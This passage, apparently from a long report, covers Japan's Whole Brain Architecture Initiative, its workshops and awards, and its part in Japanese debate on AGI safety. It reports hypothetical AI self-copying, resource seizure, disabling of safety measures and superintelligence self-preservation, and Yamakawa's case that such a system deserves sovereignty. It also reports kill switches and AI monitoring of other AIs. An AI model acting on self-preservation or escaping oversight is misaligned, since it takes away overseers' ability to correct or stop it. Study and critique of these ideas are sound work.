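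A second workshop followed on 24 February 2025. *[Call for Participation] The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, Yamakawa (2025) describes it as part of a hackathon for a publicly funded research programme on the biology of behaviour change. The programme supported both workshops, and Yamakawa's grant at the university appears to belong to it. By then WBAI was reaching neuroscientists through their own projects, whereas its early meetings had relied on a general audience of engineers and students.

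WBAI also gives an annual Incentive Award for work towards brain-inspired AGI. The 2026 prize is 50,000 yen, a few hundred dollars, and a certificate. Yamakawa (2026), in *[Deadline Extended] WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, invited nominations from an international mailing list for computational neuroscientists and extended the deadline to 31 May because the application form had stopped working. He listed four recent winners:

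| Year | Winner | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Meysam Hashemi, INSERM and Aix-Marseille University | Computer models of individual patients' brains |
| 2025 | Aran Nayebi, Carnegie Mellon University | Reverse-engineering natural intelligence with embodied agents and whole-brain data |
| 2024 | David Rawlinson | Biologically grounded neural architectures |
| 2023 | Sūn Yùwěi | Algorithms that use global workspace theory, an account of how the brain shares information widely |

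The award has gone to people well outside Japan. But none of Yamakawa's descriptions mentions BRA data, so the list is better evidence of WBAI's contacts than of demand for its specifications.

He planned to present the 2026 award at the 11th WBA symposium in the summer or autumn. Whether it took place is not known.

### SIG-AGI in 2026

Three of the four founding officers of SIG-AGI, the AGI group inside JSAI, still hold the same posts they held in 2015. Yamakawa is chair, and Arakawa and Satoru Shimada are secretaries. In March 2026, SIG-AGI listed Yamakawa and Arakawa under WBAI. Rafal Rzepka of Hokkaido University was chief secretary, and Kotaro Funakoshi of the Institute of Science Tokyo was the third secretary. WBAI people thus held two of the five posts, including the chair, but the group belongs to JSAI.

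SIG-AGI's 32nd meeting, on 19 March 2026, had seven talks, only one or two of them about the brain. Researchers from the telecoms company NTT spoke about how a network's layout affects irregular firing in spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of real neurons. Hidemoto Nakada, Ichisugi and colleagues presented Pro5Lang, a programming language in which an AI agent would write its own programs. The brain is not in the talk's title, but Ichisugi had earlier described the language as a core part of his brain-like AGI design.

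Conversational AI and language took up more of the afternoon. A group from the Advanced Institute of Industrial Technology in Tokyo gave two talks, one on dialogue systems that detect and fill gaps in their knowledge and one on job-interview practice with a large language model. Funakoshi co-authored a talk on a model that generates words and actions together.

The other two talks were about norms. Roy Siegelmann of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the invited lecture, on the tension between making language models follow human norms and keeping them truthful. A speaker from a Tokyo law firm discussed societies of AI agents and the certification of AGI. The group's statement of purpose defines AGI by its breadth and ability to generalise, and does not mention the brain.

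Brain-inspired work has had more room at JSAI's annual conference. Yamakawa helped to organise sessions there in 2022, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 he spoke after a team from Osaka University and a national communications institute (Nakagi, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2024). Brain-inspired work also attracts people with no obvious link to WBAI. At the 2026 conference, *An AGI Architecture with Hemispheric Integration of Monad-Modules* (Hirakata, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposed a design modelled on the two halves of the brain. Rzepka was a co-author, but the lead author came from the National Maritime Research Institute.

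### Ichisugi's verdict

At the 37th study meeting in 2023, Ichisugi listed what had changed over the previous decade. He cited work by Jeff Hawkins, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio as self-described brain-inspired AI that had not succeeded, and contrasted it with the success of transformers, diffusion models and large language models. He also thought that hardly anyone still argued that AGI was impossible, and that people had lost their illusions about collective intelligence as the internet reached the masses. He did not apply the point about collective intelligence to WBAI, though Yamakawa had once placed similar hopes in an open community.

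He suggested that the failure may have been due to the researchers' shallow knowledge of the two fields. He presented BRA-driven development as a response to the shortage of people who understood both, but urged his audience to learn both anyway if they could. He still believed that someone with deep enough knowledge of both could build a human-like AGI.

Ichisugi's explanation looks weaker in 2026, when some industry leaders say that AGI has already arrived through the kind of methods he called unlike the brain. The people who built large language models did not need a deep understanding of neuroscience. And Hassabis, one of his own examples, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

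Ichisugi's lecture explains this better. He thinks the cortex is probably a kind of Bayesian network, which combines evidence according to the rules of probability, and he said that many earlier models had been converging on this idea. The research then stalled because large simulations were too difficult. Transformers, by contrast, kept improving as engineers gave them more data and computing power. Brain-inspired designs also depend on discoveries that neuroscientists have yet to make. The Science Council of Japan (2026) said in *生物知性と人工知性の融合が生み出す未来*, a notice for a public symposium in May, that there was still no unified understanding of how the brain computes.

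Ichisugi kept working on his own design. At JSAI's 2025 conference, Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) presented *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計*, which describes an agent that would have separate memories for events and facts and learn programs for acting, reasoning and conversation. Ichisugi told the audience that he planned to retire in March 2026, at the end of the fiscal year.

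The success of other methods undermines the claim in the title of Yamakawa's 2021 paper that referring to the brain would accelerate the development of AGI. It does less to weaken the argument that brain-like AI would be easier for people to understand. Arakawa made that argument in 2019, and Yamakawa made it central to his invitation to the 2024 workshop, in which he said that brain-like systems would be highly interpretable and compatible with humans. This remains a hypothesis, since nobody has built a whole-brain system from BRA data and compared it with a language model. Neuroscientists are still debating whether their field can lead to better AI. The brain-imaging centre CiNet (2026) scheduled a conference in Osaka for October 2026 on that question and on whether neuroscientists should keep using AI models that stray from biology.

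## WBAI in Japanese discussion of AGI ethics and safety

In 2015, Yamakawa told Japanese readers that people could keep the dangers of advanced AI small if they worked out how to control it in time. By 2024, he was urging them to prepare for a world in which nobody could control it. WBAI first presented brain-like AI as a way to build AGI safely, and later as a way for people to live alongside AGI that somebody else might build.

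### What audiences heard in 2015

Much of the August 2015 Dentsu interview was about the singularity, the point at which AI begins to design AI more intelligent than itself. Yamakawa expected it to happen over a period of years, since AI would speed up human research well before it could do research without humans. He hoped for a "soft" singularity that people would notice only once it was over.

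Yamakawa also described AI researcher Steve Omohundro's warning that an AI with a simple goal may acquire dangerous ones while pursuing it. A program told only to win at chess might copy itself across the internet, because it cannot learn while switched off. It might also seize computing power and come to treat people as obstacles. As a remedy, Yamakawa cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had called for designing an AI's values carefully and containing it. Yamakawa thought this kind of risk would become small enough if researchers studied control thoroughly before AI overtook them.

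Ichisugi spoke about the risks of human-like AI at WIRED Japan's Singularity Summit in Tokyo on 29 September. According to Dentsu-ho, the economy ministry co-hosted the event, which drew more than 600 people, WIRED Japan's largest audience up to then. Dentsu-ho reports that he thought AI could not wipe out humanity while it was only a tool, though criminals or a would-be world ruler could misuse it. In his view, once AI became more intelligent than people, a runaway system might disable every safety measure. He did not think AI could take humanity's place if humans died out, because machines lack the resilience of living things and would probably perish too, so people had to remain in charge.

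His two co-founders, Yamakawa and Matsuo, later took nearly the opposite view. In *Life revolution scenario*, they proposed that humanity hand technological leadership to a society of digital life forms. They argued that humans face a series of obstacles to controlling ever more powerful technology, and that a digital society could overcome all of them and make life last.

### Harmony and a public good

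WBAI's fullest statement of its aims in English is in an interview Yamakawa gave in April 2017 to the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), published that October, gives WBAI's vision as "to create a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity" and its mission as promoting open development of the whole brain architecture, so that human-friendly AGI becomes a public good. WBAI was aiming for AGI by around 2030, the average estimate of the people involved.

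Yamakawa also quoted his own July 2015 vision of augmented humans and public AIs forming a single ecosystem. No person could understand all of it, but people could control its basic direction. In the transcript, the happiness of individuals is balanced against the survival of humankind "under the purview of a superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The shorter version, the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), changes this to "under the support of superintelligence". This makes the AI a helper, whereas the original wording seems to put it in charge. Yamakawa's later work moved between these two positions.

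WBAI said in a notice reproduced on the bookmarking site Hatena that the Asilomar AI Principles, the Future of Life Institute's 2017 guidelines for AI research, had greatly influenced its ideals. WBAI and Ayako Fukui of the Tokyo AI company Araya helped translate the principles into Japanese.

### Is brain-like AGI safer?

Yamakawa's safety argument has three premises: people can understand a brain-like AGI more easily, its behavior and values will be more like theirs, and open development will spread its benefits.

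In 2017, he said that people would find it comparatively easy to communicate with a superintelligence designed to think like a human. He later called the underlying property "brain-based interpretability". If each computation corresponds to activity in a known part of the nervous system, researchers can use their knowledge of the brain to interpret what the AI is doing, including anything like pain or empathy.

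This works only as far as neuroscientists understand the brain, and they do not yet know what much of its activity means. The modules also learn from data, so an engineer may know that a module plays the part of the hippocampus but be unable to tell what it has learned. Yamakawa told the institute that understanding what deep networks learn had become an important technical hurdle. A brain-like layout would help an investigator see where to look and which modules exchange information, but this falls well short of reading the system's intentions.

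The premise about values has more problems. Yamakawa's example was an AI that looks after children and so needs to understand their feelings. But understanding a feeling is different from caring about it, and people who understand others well can use that understanding to manipulate them. A human-like mind could also have human faults, such as the tendency to value one's compatriots above humanity as a whole, which Yamakawa mentioned in the same interview.

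A similar structure also does not guarantee similar values. On the usual account, the basal ganglia determine how an animal learns from rewards, but something else determines what counts as a reward. Two machines with the same architecture could therefore pursue quite different goals. Yamakawa accepted part of this. He said the Dwango laboratory was studying how children form a naive understanding of the physical world because an AI that did not acquire knowledge as a child does would not grow as a human does. If so, WBAI would need to copy a human upbringing as well as a human brain, and the BRA method covers only the brain.

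Even if WBAI succeeded in building AI that resembles the brain, the resemblance might not last. In 2015, Yamakawa conceded that once AI started designing its own successors, those successors would not necessarily resemble the brain. In 2017, he guessed that AI might go from the intelligence of one person to that of all humanity in a few days or months. If he was right on both points, the resemblance could disappear soon after it began to matter.

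The case for openness starts from a concern about who will own AGI. A WBAI text on the website of the Embassy of Japan in Bulgaria refers to concern that the enormous wealth expected from AI may be unevenly distributed. Yamakawa argued that if many people built AGI together on a shared platform, it would be hard for anyone to monopolize it.

His own account of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) is the best argument against this. He compared the past to a large field in which everyone carries a bamboo spear, and the future to a small room in which everyone has a bomb. Ten people in the room might watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not. He said the biggest problem would be growth in the number of decision-makers able to cause human extinction. Publishing the design of an AGI could increase that number.

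Yamakawa did not address the conflict directly, but he suggested a network kill switch, AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and control by governments, companies and bodies such as the United Nations. These measures might restrain an AGI that runs in a few known data centres, but would do much less to restrain copies that anyone could build and run. He admitted that a good strategy for complete safety remained elusive.

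### From control to mutual alignment

In December 2019, Yamakawa suggested on social media that the singularity might mark the limit of evolution's basic strategy, in which independent and diverse organisms compete locally. The evolutionary linguist Kazuo Okanoya and the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase joined the discussion, and WBAI announced a seminar on the subject for March 2020.

By 2024, Yamakawa had turned the idea into a research programme. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) asked how humanity could survive if it could not control superintelligence as it wished. He assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive and would want to preserve itself, so he argued that researchers should study its likely motives, look for ways to influence it, and help people adapt. He acknowledged that someone might still find a way to control it, in which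 case the work might never be needed. He also took the proposal to JSAI's AGI group in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024).

Yamakawa explained the role of brain-like AI at a symposium for the 30th anniversary of a university in Niigata. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) warned that humanity might be unable to control superintelligence and might not survive as a result. The usual response is alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Yamakawa objected that alignment researchers treat superintelligence as a tool to be controlled, and thought this approach had limits.

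He also had a moral objection. A superintelligence might try to preserve itself and might "feel" pain or discomfort, by which he meant a cognitive response to its situation. If it did, he argued, people who oppose discrimination should recognise it as a new species with sovereignty and dignity. He instead proposed mutual alignment, in which humanity and superintelligence adjust to each other and respect each other's sovereignty and dignity.

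The two sides would need a go-between. A human-brain-like AGI could think in a human way at close to the speed of a superintelligence, and people could interpret it through what they know of the brain. Yamakawa gave it five possible roles:

| Role | What the brain-like AGI would do |
| --- | --- |
| Explainer | Simulate human thought and behaviour so that other superintelligences can understand people |
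| Evangelist | Explain to people how those superintelligences think and what they have decided among themselves |
| Preserver | Carry on human culture, with values close to ours and perhaps a virtual body |
| Successor | Live on as humanity's descendant |
| Advocate | Argue among superintelligences for the survival and welfare of living humans |

The plan no longer depends on WBAI building AGI first. Yamakawa wanted to be ready to convert the first AGI into a brain-like form, whoever built it, and said WBAI would publish the design information as soon as possible. But the builder would have to agree to the conversion, and a company with a working AGI might have little reason to rebuild it to a different design.

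The bridge has weaknesses. People could not easily check whether it was translating a superintelligence faithfully, and Yamakawa acknowledged in his research programme that it might be limited in how accurately it could convey a superintelligence's intentions. Its interests as humanity's successor could also conflict with its role as humanity's advocate, since it would be arguing to keep the people it expects to take over from. The moral argument is also open to dispute, because a cognitive response to damage may involve no suffering.

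The larger difficulty is the imbalance of power. Mutual adjustment between humans usually works because each side can help or hurt the other, but a superintelligence might need nothing from people. In the research programme, Yamakawa considered giving humanity some leverage, such as a switch for a worldwide electromagnetic attack, or a bluff that humanity had various kill switches. He warned that such measures could destroy trust. They also conflict with a relationship based on respect for each other's dignity.

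Yamakawa put his proposal to the public in June 2025 in *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which asked people to sign a statement that humanity's best hope was for humans, AIs and other intelligences to flourish together and protect one another. A commenter raised a similar problem, replying that equal coexistence would require solving the alignment or control problem first. Another reader answered that coexistence need not be equal, and that the approach might help if superintelligence turned out to be partly aligned. That is a fair defence, but it makes mutual alignment a supplement to ordinary alignment research, whereas the Niigata paper presents it as a more realistic way to reduce the risk. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), by other researchers, also proposes that humans and superintelligence shape their values together, and concedes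 that harmony would not be guaranteed.

At the first public dialogue on the manifesto, someone asked Yamakawa what humans could offer AIs. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he said AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over a long time. An AI could perhaps learn this from records, without preserving the societies themselves. He also proposed an "immune system" of AIs that restrain rogue AIs, a treaty between humans and AIs, and a transition from human leadership to joint leadership and then to government led by AI.

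In March 2026, JSAI's journal published an article by Yamakawa and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji on the "enduring value" of human-brain-like AGI. The contents list in the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence Vol.41 No.2 (Mar. 2026)* (2026) gives the subtitle as "Experiential Understanding and Partial Knowability". The title suggests the article argues that brain-like AGI would remain valuable even after other kinds of general AI exist. The article appeared in a special issue on AI and neuroscience. The same number of the journal also had a special issue on AI regulation, with no contributors from WBAI.

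### The AI Alignment Network

The main organisation to come out of these discussions is the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese nonprofit. Its chair, Takahashi, had been writing about the long-term future of AI for some time. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) is an English version of a paper he gave at JSAI's 2018 conference. Arakawa helped to translate it, and Yamakawa was one of Takahashi's technical advisers.

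Takahashi (2024) presented ALIGN's plans in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, a conference talk that June. His slides date its founding to September 2024, after the talk, so the year is presumably an error for 2023. The five directors he listed were himself, Yamakawa, Araya's Ryota Kanai and Ippei Fujisawa, and Yusuke Hayashi of the company Digital Design. ALIGN thus shared two directors with WBAI's circle, but it was a separate organisation and had just as many directors from Araya.

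Takahashi thought Japan had actively discussed AI governance but had concentrated on immediate problems such as bias, privacy and copyright, and had paid little attention to long-term risks. Few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. He considered this a missed opportunity, because Japan was the only Asian member of the G7 and had many researchers. Over the next eighteen months, ALIGN aimed to make alignment and safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan.

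ALIGN had already held webinars, study groups and, with JSAI, a contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence. It had about 100 active members in its online workspace and was about to start what Takahashi called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Its research included a study of how transformers, the networks behind large language models, discover structure in their training data, and a project on whether a society of humans, AIs and superintelligences could be stable. The transformer study did not depend on brain-like AI, so ALIGN's technical agenda was wider than WBAI's.

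ALIGN has remained small. In *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, a 2026 appeal, Koskinen, a volunteer director of another group, AI Safety Tokyo, wrote that ALIGN had six board members, monthly panel talks and almost no budget. Koskinen was seeking money for groups like these and so had a reason to emphasize how little they had. Koskinen also wrote that Japanese politicians and the public had barely heard of existential risks from AI, which suggests that ALIGN had not achieved Takahashi's goal.

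On 1 January 2026, ALIGN created an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter with Yamakawa as chair. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (Yamakawa, 2026), he said the chapter would build on his manifesto and his research on life after the singularity. Its council includes a legal philosopher from Keio University, a phenomenologist from Hokkaido University and a computational neuroscientist from Okinawa. Mutual alignment now has an organisation outside WBAI, with people from more disciplines.

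### Influence on guidelines and government

WBAI's closest link to official AI ethics was its vice-chair, Matsuo, who chaired JSAI's ethics committee when the society adopted its ethical guidelines in 2017. The committee's slides from June 2016 list nine members, including Hase and a science journalist but not Yamakawa.

In a statement on the guidelines, Matsuo (2017) wrote that the committee had drafted them in early 2016, discussed them at JSAI's conference that June and taken comments online. Ethics specialists and JSAI's editorial committee also commented. Yamakawa, then JSAI's deputy chief editor, may have contributed through the editorial committee, but Matsuo named neither him nor WBAI.

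Two features of the guidelines resemble WBAI's ideas. The preamble describes AI research as aiming at AI with human-like intelligence that learns and acts autonomously, though human-like intelligence was an aim of AI research long before WBAI. Article 9 extends the guidelines to AI itself, which Yamakawa described in 2017 as one of their special characteristics. But Matsuo explained the article by reference to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Astro Boy and Doraemon, and said it was meant to start a discussion about what it would mean for AI to be a member of society. There was no immediate plan to enforce the guidelines, for example by checking papers submitted to the society.

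People from WBAI were also involved in the government's early work on AI. Takahashi took part as an expert in the communications ministry's work on its 2017 draft guidelines for AI research and development. Yamakawa recalled suggesting a network kill switch in connection with the ministry's international forum, which Nikkei's announcement dates to 13 and 14 March 2017. Takahashi's role gave him a chance to influence the draft, but neither his role nor Yamakawa's suggestion is evidence that the ministry adopted an idea from WBAI. JSAI's ethics committee was separately connected to this work through its member Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo, who was technical adviser to the subcommittee on AI development principles.

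WBAI is not known to have contributed to the government's 2019 principles for human-centred AI or to the Hiroshima AI Process, the international framework Japan launched in 2023. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) traces its founding in February 2024 to the Hiroshima process. Koskinen puts the institute's staff at about 30 and its latest budget at $56 million, and describes its work as mainly standards, international coordination and some model testing.

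Beneficial AI Tokyo, a one-day workshop in October 2017, is a clearer case of WBAI knowing people involved without having a formal role. According to the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, the organisers were the university's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center, Araya and two Cambridge research centres. Matsuo was on the advisory council for the university and JSAI's ethics committee, and spoke on a panel for the Japan Deep Learning Association. The programme does not list WBAI, Yamakawa or Takahashi. Kanai, in *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告*, told the communications ministry that 90 people took part, under a rule that nobody would reveal who had said what. WBAI members may have been among them.

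*The Tokyo Statement*, the joint declaration of the Beneficial AI Tokyo workshop, calls for cooperation instead of competition, and for safe AI that accords with the values of the communities that use it. WBAI also hoped for open collaboration, but the Asilomar principles call for similar cooperation, and the statement mentions neither AGI nor the brain. The link with WBAI was mainly through individuals. Fukui, who had worked on the Asilomar translation, was on the organising committee, and Kanai, who led the event for Araya, later co-founded ALIGN with Takahashi.

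The workshop followed a larger symposium on AI and society, which drew 560 people over two days. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind who spoke there, found Japanese researchers more willing than Western ones to discuss human-level AI and consciousness, though most were more interested in near-term ethics (*Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, 2017). WBAI therefore had a receptive audience for talk of AGI, but the distant future was not that audience's main interest.

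Several other groups worked on these questions independently of WBAI. The University of Tokyo's AI center held a symposium on the ethics and law of AI and robots in 2018 and joined the Partnership on AI, an international body founded by technology companies. Araya and the British company Conjecture hosted a conference on alignment in Japan in 2023. AI Safety Tokyo, founded in January 2023, runs a regular seminar on safety research and works alongside ALIGN. It also hosted a technical conference on AI safety in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 conference moved to Oxford, which Koskinen blamed on the lack of a funded research community in Tokyo.
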